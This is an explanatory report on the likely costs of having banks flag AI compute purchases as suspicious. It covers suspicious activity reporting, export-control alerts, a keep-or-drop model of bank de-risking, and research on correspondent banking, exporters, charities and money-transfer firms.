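# The costs of adding AI compute purchases to banks' red-flag lists

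## What a financial red-flag list is, and how AI compute could be added

Banks in most countries must monitor customers' accounts for signs of crime and report anything that looks suspicious to the government. Governments help them by publishing lists of warning signs, or red flags. A classic example is a customer who repeatedly deposits cash in amounts just below the level that the bank must report. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 requires banks to report suspicious activity, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, publishes many of the lists. Banks file their confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN.

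Most red flags concern crimes such as fraud, laundering drug money and human trafficking. Since 2022 some have also covered evasion of export controls, the rules on which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. A few AI governance researchers have suggested that banks also look out for purchases of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, servers and rented cloud capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. The cost would depend mostly on what happens to lawful customers who match the red flag.

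### One payment, from the account to the report

A hypothetical company with twelve employees buys AI servers and rents them out by the hour. It wires $3 million to a server seller.

The bank's checks start when the company opens its account, long before the wire. In a process called customer due diligence, the bank has to find out what the company does, what payments to expect from it, and who its beneficial owners are (the people who ultimately own or control it). FinCEN proposed changes to this process on November 17, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the rule would make permanent an exemption from verifying the owners again each time an existing customer opens another account. It would also state explicitly that banks may ask for more information about owners when that helps them manage a risk.

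The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the manual that US bank examiners work from. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the software banks usually use to monitor transactions. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as a filter for transfers above a certain amount or to certain places. Others compare a payment with the customer's history or with payments by similar customers. Either kind could flag a $3 million wire from a company that normally pays bills of $40,000.

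The result is an alert, which means only that someone should take a look. FFIEC notes that many legitimate events raise a red flag just because they don't fit the account's normal pattern, such as the sale of a house, a gift or an inheritance. These are false positives, meaning lawful customers or transactions that a red flag marks as suspicious.

An analyst then reviews the customer's file and past transactions and searches the web. The analyst checks whether the server company has a website, whether the seller exists, and whether a purchase of this size makes sense for a business that rents out servers. If the analyst is satisfied, the case is closed and the company never hears about it. If not, the case goes to a person or committee with the authority to decide whether to file a SAR.

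The threshold for filing a suspicious activity report is low. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with the federal bank regulators, a bank must file if at least $5,000 is involved and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction meets certain criteria, such as involving illegal activity or having no apparent lawful purpose. The bank doesn't have to prove or even investigate a crime, since that is the job of law enforcement. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, from when a review gives it reason to call the activity suspicious. An alert alone doesn't start the filing period.

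The bank may not tell our server company that it has filed a SAR, so the company won't know about a mistaken one and can't correct it. Regulators have clarified that a bank may discuss possible fraud with a customer it has reported, as long as it doesn't reveal the report (Law360, *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*). Federal law also shields the bank from civil liability for filing.

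A SAR doesn't itself stop the payment or close the account, but it can lead the bank to do so. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for when to end the relationship with a customer after repeated reports. If the police want an account kept open so they can watch it, the bank should get that request in writing, but the decision is still the bank's.

### What a red flag does in law

In anti-money-laundering law, a red flag doesn't forbid a payment, and a match doesn't by itself require a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). For example, banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and breaking up a deposit to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. A deposit close to $10,000 is a well-known red flag for structuring, but FinCEN said in 2025 that it isn't enough to require a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to think that the customer is trying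 to avoid the report.

Still, the FFIEC counts government advisories among the ways banks spot unusual activity, and a bank that ignored a published warning sign would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to suspect anything. A compliance officer worried about this has two easy ways to stay safe.

Overcompliance means doing more than the law requires out of fear of penalties or uncertainty about the rules, as when a bartender asks a sixty-year-old for proof of age. De-risking means ending or restricting service to a whole class of customers instead of judging and managing the risk of each, as when a car rental firm turns away everyone under 25, including careful drivers. A bank that overcomplies might question the server company for three weeks about a routine order. A bank that de-risks could tell the company that it no longer serves businesses that deal in AI hardware.

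### How export controls entered the system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Compliance was mainly the exporter's responsibility until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States then involved banks as well, because it wanted to keep electronics and other parts away from the Russian military. Matthew Axelrod, then the official in charge of export enforcement, explained why banks matter in a BIS press release (2024): "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction."

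On June 28, 2022, FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert, about Russian and Belarusian evasion of export controls. They issued a supplement on May 19, 2023. They asked banks to include the key term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in any SAR on the subject. A key term links a report to a particular alert so that investigators can find it.

On November 6, 2023 the two agencies extended the arrangement to the rest of the world. In a joint notice, FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), they introduced a second tag, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, and a new list of red flags. Among them are:

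- a company with little or no web presence
- a customer who won't say who will use the goods
- a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business
- a buyer who pays far above the market price
- a delivery address that seems to belong to a mail centre or a logistics company
- a payment that somebody reroutes at the last minute from a country of concern through another country

FinCEN and BIS add that "no single financial red flag is necessarily indicative of illicit or suspicious activity", and that banks should weigh all the circumstances. But they also ask banks to read any descriptions they have of the goods and to scrutinise "disruptive technology". Their list of such technology includes AI chips and graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), along with quantum and hypersonic technology. So AI hardware has been one item among many in the American red-flag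 system since 2023.

The next step placed more responsibility on banks. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 9, 2024) explains General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone, including a foreign bank, from financing or servicing goods that fall under the export regulations while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of a violation, and it may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

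BIS accepts that banks know far less than exporters about the goods and usually can't judge a shipment before processing the payment. It therefore doesn't expect banks to check payments for red flags in real time, although it does recommend screening cross-border payments likely to involve exports against certain lists of restricted parties. BIS says banks should check for other red flags after processing the payment. Anything a bank finds then counts as knowledge when the same customer makes the next payment.

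BIS singles out four red flags that may be enough on their own to establish knowledge:

- The customer refuses to give details about end-users, end use or ownership.
- A party's name matches, or is similar to, a name on a restricted-party list.
- A company shares premises with certain blacklisted parties, or uses an address that BIS has identified as a high diversion risk.
- Somebody changes the payment route at the last minute, away from a country of concern.

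A bank can clear such a flag, for instance by getting a copy of the export licence from the customer. If it can't clear the flag, BIS recommends that it refuse further transactions with the parties, and warns that it otherwise risks liability. In the SAR system, by contrast, a red flag is a reason to investigate, and the worst result for the customer is usually a report that it never sees. After a bank files a SAR, however, BIS may send it further information that does establish knowledge. BIS then expects the bank to prevent future violations, "including, if appropriate, by terminating a customer relationship".

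The law firm MassPoint reports in *BIS Guidance* that some banks responded with broad export-compliance protocols and required exporters to supply export-specific information about their business. It is hard to tell from that description whether those banks were overcomplying or just complying.

### Two things a compute red flag could look for

People who want banks to watch AI compute have two different targets in mind, and they are easy to run together.

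Diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a forbidden buyer, place or use, is already illegal. If the charges hold up, it also happens on a large scale. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) report in a joint statement that prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The statement was an update on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the Commerce Department began to investigate in 2024 for possible export violations. The departments credit the start of that case to their own monitoring for chip diversion and don't mention a bank's report. SARs are confidential, so they may still have played a part, but the statement doesn't show that they did.

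For this target, the government itself proposed using banks, in its 2023 notice and 2024 guidance. Pressure on banks may also be growing. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, warns that enforcement risk now extends beyond chip makers and exporters to financial institutions and data centre operators.

The other target is a covert developer, meaning a company, person or group that secretly trains frontier AI in breach of a rule or agreement. This target is mostly hypothetical because no international agreement that caps AI training is in force. But drafts exist, and people who take such agreements seriously want ways to detect violations. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out how inspectors might find all the relevant chips.

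The most direct proposal comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), whose *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs, including financial intelligence. Governments could require banks to "flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware", to monitor payments to known chip manufacturers, and to compare the financial data with customs records. As a precedent, they cite FinCEN's suspicious activity report (SAR) system, including a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's SAR exposed an international bribery scheme, leading to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in proceeds. They also note that buyers could evade the method by using shell companies.

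Later work is more optimistic but adds little detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year, because covert projects are expensive and "might leave a substantial money trail". It lists the paper by Wasil and colleagues as the earlier work on this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering developers who spread a training run over many small sites to avoid notice. It compares a developer who splits up compute purchases to a criminal who splits up cash deposits.

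Splitting up a compute purchase differs from structuring, which is a crime because it evades a $10,000 reporting rule. Nobody has to report a GPU purchase of any size to FinCEN, so a company that buys its servers in six batches isn't evading a rule and may just be short of cash. Banks would need a reporting threshold for compute before they could look for buyers trying to stay below it.

The case for adding compute is still reasonable. Frontier training needs a lot of expensive hardware that somebody has to pay for, and banks already have the staff, the software and a legal channel to the government. A bank can also see payments to several sellers, each of whom knows only about its own sales. Nobody in this literature expects bank monitoring to be enough on its own. Wasil and colleagues want several imperfect methods that make up for each other's gaps, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine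 Compute Governance?* concedes that no single intelligence tool would defeat a determined state.

States are also an awkward case because a bank files its suspicious activity reports (SARs) with its own government. That works if a private company is hiding a project from the authorities. If the government is running the project, the reports would go to the violator, and other countries would learn something only from payments that passed through their own banks.

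The two targets also call for different red flags. A smuggler has to lie about something, usually the buyer or the destination, and most of the 2023 flags are ways to notice such lies. A covert developer might not lie to the bank at all. It could be a real company that buys servers from an honest seller at the market price and does nothing illegal until months later, inside the data centre. A red flag for that buyer would have to be based on the purchase itself, either its size or how unusual it was for the company. Rented capacity is even harder to flag, since a payment to a cloud company could just as well be for web hosting.

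### What exists in December 2026

FinCEN does not appear to have published an alert devoted to AI chips. Its public list had none as of June 2026, and the only alerts and notices on it with export controls in the title were the three issued with BIS in 2022 and 2023. The alerts that followed in the autumn covered other subjects. FinCEN (2026) warned in September about investment scams run from overseas, and in October about the A7 network, a shadow-banking operation that Iran used to evade sanctions, as Newsroom America reported. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) describes warnings from the end of October about cross-border payments through money services businesses and the abuse of charities. FinCEN also issues confidential advisories, so there could be one on chips.

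BIS published red flags specifically for chips in May 2025. On November 16, 2026, it issued new controls on advanced chips and on some remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley summarises these controls in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

American banks already have to report suspected chip smuggling, and they have a tag for those reports. Red flags for compute purchases in themselves, for cloud bills, or for detecting secret training runs have been proposed, but FinCEN has not issued any.

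## Why banks drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each one

Banks pay to confirm that their customers are honest, and for a small account the checks can cost more than the account brings in. The bank then has a reason to close the account even if it doesn't suspect the customer of anything. A simple formula shows how this happens and why it tends to affect many similar customers at once.

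### The keep-or-drop formula

Suppose a bank keeps a customer only if R − K − qL is above zero, where:

- R is the revenue the bank earns from the customer in a year
- K is the yearly cost of checking the customer
- q is the chance, each year, that the customer brings the bank a penalty
- L is the size of that penalty

The last term, qL, is the expected penalty. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $20 million costs the bank an average of $2,000 annually.

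If the twelve-person company that buys AI servers and rents them out brings its bank $5,000 a year and checking it costs $1,000, the bank has $4,000 left. The expected penalty is the $2,000 above, so the bank still comes out $2,000 ahead and keeps the account.

Now the government publishes a red flag for purchases of AI servers. The bank has to find out who will use the machines, read contracts and perhaps hire a specialist, so K rises to $6,000. The account now loses $3,000 a year, although the company is no more likely to be a smuggler than before.

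A customer worth $2 million a year barely notices the same red flag:

| Customer | R | K | qL | Left for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before the red flag | $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Small, after the red flag | $5,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| Large, after the red flag | $2,000,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $1,992,000 |

The bank would drop the small company even if q were zero, because the check alone costs more than the account earns. It would drop the large customer only if q reached almost 10% a year. So under the red flag, whether a customer keeps its account depends mostly on how much it pays the bank. Before the flag, the bank dropped customers who brought in less than $3,000. The flag raises that cut-off to $8,000.

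Whether K could rise that much depends on who does the checking. The best cost figures come from *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking* (Artingstall, Dove and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks. At one large UK bank, a detailed risk assessment of a corporate customer cost about £160 and a senior expert's review about £220. These costs are small, even though they leave out front-office work and at least a quarter of back-office compliance costs. An outside investigator's report cost £7,000 to £20,000. A compute red flag that an analyst can clear at a desk would therefore hardly matter, but one that requires outside expertise could wipe out the profit on most small business accounts.

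A red flag can also raise q, the chance of a penalty. That is the chance that the customer breaks the law multiplied by the chance that the authorities then penalise the bank for it. Publishing a warning sign doesn't change how likely the customer is to break the law, but it makes a penalty more likely if they do, because the bank can no longer say that nobody warned it. If q went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, the expected penalty would rise to $5,000, and the bank would lose $1,000 a year on the server company's account even without any extra checking.

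Artingstall and colleagues found that banks had little interest in charging customers more instead of dropping them. In the example, an extra $3,000 a year would let the bank break even, and the company might happily pay it. But some bankers thought higher fees would look almost like a bribe to keep undesirable business. Others worried that the fees would reveal a customer's risk rating, or that the regulator would consider them unfair. The researchers thought some banks were being too cautious, and described the result as a form of market failure.

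### Why judging each customer often gives the same result

Part of K is the cost of finding out which customers are risky, and a bank saves that money if it doesn't check. Suppose it has 200 customers like the server company. Checking them all would cost $1.2 million a year, but they bring in only $1 million. Refusing to serve any small AI hardware business costs almost nothing to administer.

Regulators object to this. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, criticised "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" without seriously considering each customer's risk. Some banks have come close to doing that openly. The FCA's *International perspectives on de-risking* (2023) reports that, also in 2014, a committee at New Zealand's Kiwibank decided to drop every money remittance company whose business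 model didn't fit the bank's risk appetite, and to take on no new ones of that kind.

Most banks say they decide case by case. Artingstall and colleagues reviewed banks' policy statements and found no overt policy of refusing a whole sector on money-laundering grounds, but they doubted that this made much difference. Banks score customers on traits such as their industry, the countries they deal with and the products they use, and businesses of the same kind share most of these traits. A bank that sets a maximum score can therefore assess every customer separately and consistently and still remove nearly all of a group.

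To keep a customer whose risk score is too high, staff need solid information that the customer is safer than it looks. The researchers compare this to proving a negative. The server company could produce its contracts and website, but it would struggle to show that no future renter will misuse the machines.

The decision can also spread from bank to bank. Smaller banks rely on correspondent banks, which make foreign payments and hold foreign currency for them. Some large banks give smaller ones lists of customer types they don't want to handle. A small bank may see no problem with the server company and still turn it away, because losing its correspondent would hurt the bank far more than losing one account.

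### What the formula leaves out

To use the formula, a bank needs to know q and L. Banks usually don't, and most of the banks that Artingstall and colleagues interviewed didn't do this calculation explicitly. Their staff had a general feel for what an account earned and cost. One interviewee said banks have 300 years of experience in measuring ordinary losses and very little in measuring money-laundering risk.

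People guessing at L tend to remember the biggest cases. HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug money passed through its accounts, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $8.9 billion in 2014 for doing business with parties under US sanctions. With HSBC's penalty in place of the $20 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance costs $192,000 a year, and hardly any small business is worth that to a bank. This calculation is wrong because those penalties were for serious failures in the banks' own controls, and no single small customer caused them. Regulators have said so too, but Artingstall and colleagues found no evidence that this changed what banks did.

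Keeping a bad customer can also cost a bank far more than turning away a good one. A bank that keeps a smuggler may face a penalty, but if it turns away an honest company, it loses $5,000 of revenue and probably never hears about it again. De Koker and Casanovas (2024), writing before the US reforms of 2025 and 2026, note in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* that supervisors generally didn't examine why a bank had refused someone, and that banks took this as a sign that supervisors didn't much care. Under FATF's standards, banks should end relationships whose risk they can't manage, but many places have no equally strong rule that banks should keep customers whose risk they can manage. Customers can sometimes sue over a closure, but banks consider that a much smaller danger than a terrorist-financing case.

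The most direct evidence on why banks do more than the law asks comes from a 2011 South African study that de Koker and Casanovas revisit. South African law allowed simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, and banks weren't using them. The researchers interviewed bank compliance officers to find out why, then refined the results in two workshops. They identified fourteen drivers of overcompliance, several of which would apply to a compute red flag:

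- Where a rule was unclear, compliance officers designed procedures to satisfy every reading that a regulator or court might adopt.
- They worried about penalties for the bank, and also about personal penalties and their own careers.
- They were more cautious if they believed that the supervisor wouldn't tolerate errors, and some hoped that caution would earn them leniency later.
- Senior managers wrote rigid rules because they thought it too hard to supervise front-line staff who used their own judgement.
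- Some officers lacked the expertise to interpret the law and read it too strictly.

This was a small study of one country, and it concerned identity checks, not account closures. It also dates from a time when the rules specified exactly what banks had to check. Banks now have to assess risk themselves, and de Koker and Casanovas argue that this can give the same drivers even more influence, because these assessments depend on subjective judgement and banks often lack clear standards for them.

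Personal liability matters because the people who make the decision don't share in R. An analyst who approves the server company earns the bank $2,000 but gets no credit. If the company turns out to be a front for smugglers, the analyst is on record as having approved it. Banks' internal rules can add to this caution. Artingstall and colleagues found that front-line staff at UK banks could often apply stricter controls than the compliance department required, but never weaker ones.

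Examiners' expectations can also grow well beyond the written rules. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb", that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time people came to read this as a duty to separately review any customer the bank had reported. In 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators explained that no such duty exists. They also said that a bank needn't document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN had only ever encouraged that documentation, yet the FFIEC examiners' manual said that banks "should document" such decisions, including the specific reason. In the same way, examiners could easily come to treat an optional list of compute red flags as a checklist that banks must follow.

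Some of the fear goes beyond official policy. FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to file a SAR if it has a proper process and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Bankers don't seem to count on this. *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (Money Laundering News, 2023), by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, describes banks that reject whole categories of customers because they fear examiners will judge them in hindsight. It also says banks file more than four million SARs a year partly because nobody has ever faced an enforcement action for filing too many.

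### From a suspicious activity report to a closed account

US law doesn't oblige a bank to close an account after filing a SAR. But one report often leads to another, and each makes the customer more expensive to keep.

Suppose the server company buys hardware every quarter and its bank has decided the purchases look suspicious. Under the optional schedule FinCEN describes, the bank files its first report by day 30, waits 90 days, and files the next by day 150 if the activity has continued. It always continues, because the purchases are part of the company's normal business. An analyst must write each report, which raises K.

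Repeated reports also move the decision up to senior managers and lawyers, and the FFIEC manual says that banks should have procedures for this. John Burnett, who writes about bank compliance, gave the usual practitioner's view in *questions to ask for suspect client fraud*, an online forum discussion. He considers it very likely that an account's cost and risk exceed its benefit once the bank has filed several SARs on it. He recommends a written policy on mandatory closure that branch managers and lenders can't override. That would stop a banker from protecting a favoured client, but it would also overrule the one person at the bank who might know that the server company is legitimate.

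A SAR affects q in two ways. It shows that the bank met its duty to report, but it also records that the bank suspected the customer and kept doing business with it. The second effect is stronger than usual for export controls, because BIS may respond to a SAR by giving the bank information that makes further dealings with the customer illegal.

How a bank resolves this seems to depend on what the customer is worth to it. *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an early 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, argues that for two decades banks protected themselves by filing repeated SARs on risky clients while keeping their business. Its example is Jeffrey Epstein, whom major banks kept for years despite well-known warning signs, reportedly because they expected to profit. The piece predicts that the 2025 guidance will lead banks to act on SARs, and that low-margin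 retail customers will be affected first. The prediction about small customers fits the formula. The piece's reading of the guidance is harder to accept, because FinCEN and the other agencies wrote that the guidance creates no new supervisory expectations, and it mostly relieves banks of work.

### Is low profit the real reason?

A rival explanation is that banks drop these customers because they don't make enough money from them. The US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen banks, regulators, non-profits and others. It found that profitability is the primary factor in banks' decisions (Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*). FATF had concluded in 2021 that anti-money-laundering rules aren't the main cause, though they can be a related factor.

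Some bankers agree. Rudolf Putz of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development said in TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking?* (2016) that regulation makes correspondent relationships slower and more expensive, but that ending one "is still a commercial decision". TXF, a trade finance publication, also reported causes that had little to do with crime. Falling commodity prices had cut what international banks earned from correspondent banking, and infrastructure costs were rising. Artingstall and colleagues add that banks had to hold more capital after the financial crisis, and that the largest group of accounts they closed was dormant.

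"Profitability" doesn't explain much, because it covers every term in the formula. A customer is unprofitable when R − K − qL falls below zero, which can happen because R fell or because K, q or L rose. Rosenberg herself said that the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance affects profitability. The lawyers at Money Laundering News call the Treasury's finding arguably circular and accuse the department of ignoring its own part in the problem. They represent the industry's side, but they seem right about the logic.

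Neither low revenue nor fear of penalties alone explains which accounts British banks closed. Artingstall and colleagues found that closures fell disproportionately on customers whom banks rated as high-risk, whereas low revenue alone would have led banks to drop unprofitable customers from every sector about equally. They also found that small and medium-sized firms were more exposed than large ones in the same sector, which fear of penalties alone would not explain. The formula predicts both patterns. They also describe banks closing some profitable accounts because no amount of checking could sufficiently reduce the risk of an outsized penalty, so qL outweighed even a healthy R.

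Correspondent banking is an example of how K can have the same effect. Daniel Schmand of the International Chamber of Commerce told TXF that the average cost of maintaining one correspondent relationship had risen from $40,000 to $75,000. Checking a small bank costs at least as much as checking a large one, so the increase was hardest to cover in the relationships that brought in the least revenue.

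The US statutory definition of de-risking, which Davis Polk (2023) quotes, also lists profitability, reputational risk, regulatory burdens and unclear expectations among the causes, without singling one out.

The choice matters because it affects who has to fix the problem. According to Money Laundering News, the Treasury's strategy says the government has limited authority over causes that come from banks' business decisions. That is fair about R, but governments write the rules that determine much of K and set the penalties. If a compute red flag made small cloud providers more expensive to check and banks then dropped them as unprofitable, the government would have helped make them unprofitable.

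## What studies found when banks withdrew from regions and sectors

FinCEN has never issued a red flag devoted to AI compute purchases, so nobody has measured how banks would respond to one. The closest evidence comes mostly from the 2010s, when large banks stopped serving many smaller foreign banks, and some also dropped charities and money-transfer firms. Researchers broadly agree that these withdrawals happened, but disagree about how much harm they did and whether anti-money-laundering rules caused them.

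### How many banking relationships disappeared

Most of the research concerns correspondent banks. These banks exchange payment instructions with the banks they serve through a messaging network called SWIFT, so researchers can see which banks still deal with each other. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses SWIFT data on more than 200 countries and territories. Its main measure is the number of active correspondents. If Samoa's banks exchange payment messages with three American banks, Samoa has three active correspondents in the United States.

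Between 2011 and 2018, the worldwide number fell by 20%. The number of corridors, or routes from one country to another that carry at least some payment messages, fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

Rice and von Peter found that countries FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents than others did. Offshore financial centres lost about 11 points more, and countries with a reputation for corruption also lost more. Countries with fast-growing economies lost fewer. US sanctions and short spells on FATF's list of monitored countries had little effect, which would be surprising if fear of penalties were the only reason banks withdrew.

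These results are consistent with banks avoiding risk, but banks may also find it hard to make money in countries with weak controls. Rice and von Peter partly address this by accounting for growth and trade, but they are still comparing very different countries. They call the analysis preliminary and warn that it could miss cases where banks treated all countries in a region alike.

Losing correspondents rarely cut a country off. Corridors disappeared at about half the rate of correspondents, and most payments could still go through a third country. In the network that Rice and von Peter mapped, only eight destinations couldn't receive payments even through two intermediaries, and four Pacific islands couldn't send them either.

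The number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide continued to fall and was down about 30% by 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). Over the same period, the number of payments made through these relationships rose by 61% and the total value of those payments by 37%.

The South Pacific lost about 60% of its correspondent banks, but payments didn't shrink in the countries that lost the most. Timor-Leste lost 78% of its relationships, the largest share among the seven countries studied, yet the value of its payments more than doubled. Tonga lost the smallest share, 49%, and the value of its payments fell by a third. All seven countries kept their access to foreign payments, but the remaining relationships reportedly cost more and sometimes limited which customers or transactions a local bank could put through them.

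Comparable public figures end with 2022, the last year of the Bank for International Settlements' annual series, the *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*. Pacific governments still consider this a problem, and the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low". The Forum and the World Bank are running a $68 million project that will, among other things, hire a bank to temporarily serve countries that lose their correspondents in a major currency. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) lists high compliance costs, low profits and perceived risk as the reasons global banks give for leaving.

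### What happened to exporters

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) followed exporting firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey to find out whether anyone suffered when banking relationships ended. Counting the relationships doesn't show this.

Researchers asked banks how many correspondents they had at different times, mapped the banks' branches, and identified the exporters in the same towns. For each exporter in a town where a bank had lost a correspondent, they found a similar exporter, in the same country and industry, in a town where no bank had lost one. The final sample had 23,751 firms. If the two groups followed the same trend before the loss and diverged afterwards, the loss is a plausible cause of the divergence. By the main method, they followed the same trend beforehand, although a second method showed small differences.

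Exporters in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their counterparts in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely four years later. Their export revenue was 53% lower after two years, including firms that had stopped exporting. Extra domestic sales made up for only part of the lost export revenue, and after four years the firms employed 11.8% fewer people.

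Those effects are very large, considering that a firm counted as affected if just one branch in its town belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent. The researchers later linked each firm to its own main bank instead of to every bank in town. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of them, reports the newer results. The likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. Small and young firms suffered most because they found it hardest to switch banks.

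The study's main weakness is that all its data on lost correspondents come from 23 banks, so a few unusual banks could strongly influence the results. A rougher check across 17 countries gave a result in the same direction, with exports growing 8 percentage points more slowly in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. In the version forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that some firms closed entirely.

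The study gives much stronger evidence of what followed the loss of a correspondent bank than of why the correspondent left. It attributes the departures to tougher enforcement, especially BNP Paribas's June 2014 penalty. In its survey of 91 local banks in 28 economies, the most common explanation, given by 37%, was that correspondent banking didn't bring in enough business to justify the cost of extra customer checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules, and only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers.

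Given the survey results, falling demand is an unlikely cause, but the most common answer included both low revenue and the cost of checks. The respondents were the banks that had been dropped, so they had to guess why other banks dropped them.

### What happened when a rule changed on a known date

The effect of rules is easier to isolate when they change on a known date for some countries or banks but not others. Two studies come close to meeting these conditions.

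Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used SWIFT data to study countries added to a FATF high-risk list. After a country was listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent didn't change. The paper found only limited evidence of any effect on trade.

This is fairly good evidence that an official label alone can change what banks do. FATF doesn't choose countries at random, though, and some of the missing payments may have been ones it wanted to stop. The result also fits Rice and von Peter's finding that short listings barely affected the number of correspondents, since a bank can keep a relationship open and use it less.

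Colombia tightened its controls on drug money in 2008. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. Banks that had depended on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere, including in places with little or no trafficking. Small firms that borrowed from those banks invested less, sold less and employed fewer people.

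Of all these studies, this study has the most convincing evidence linking a rule to harm for lawful businesses. But the harm arose because banks lost some of the deposits they used to make loans, not because they de-risked by deciding that the small firms were too risky. A compute red flag would be unlikely to cause the same harm, because banks don't get much of their funding from AI hardware buyers.

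### Charities and money-transfer firms

Charities are a useful comparison because FATF singled them out as a type of customer, wherever they were based. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, it described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) write in *Heat versus Light*, a review of the de-risking debate for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, that there was little evidence for this.

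Charities campaigned against the label for years, and in 2016 FATF replaced it with language about the risks of each organisation. In 2018 a compliance official at a large international bank complained at a workshop that US examiners were still asking banks for lists of the non-profits they served, which the official took as a clear signal that examiners considered non-profits especially risky. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a warning continues to have effects for some time after it is withdrawn.

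The best data on charities come from a nationally representative survey of US non-profits, which Eckert, Guinane and Hall published in 2017 as *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*. As Nance and colleagues summarise it, two-thirds of those with international accounts had trouble getting financial services. For 15% of non-profits the trouble was regular, and for another 31% it was occasional. The most common complaints were:

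- delayed wire transfers (37%)
- higher fees (33%)
- unusual or repeated requests for information (26%)

Small charities had more trouble than large ones, and groups that worked on peacebuilding were the most likely to have an account closed.

Nance and colleagues find it puzzling that charities named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, ahead of the Middle East, South Asia and other regions where one would expect more concern about terrorism. But if charities send far more wires to Europe, it could have the most delays and still the lowest rate of delay. A more serious problem is that the survey covered only non-profits. Ordinary businesses also have wires held up, so the survey can't show how much of the trouble came from being a charity.

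Money-transfer firms need bank accounts to send migrants' earnings home. Somalia has been the most worrying case, because remittances are worth more than a quarter of its economy. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money-transfer firm, and Dahabshiil went to court to delay the closure. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which had handled much of the money going from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the Somali firms it served.

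Money kept reaching Somalia, but The Banker (2023) reports that the country lost another 10% of its correspondent banking relationships in 2022. The article also quotes the head of the Somali Bankers Association on foreign banks' reluctance to handle payments from the country.

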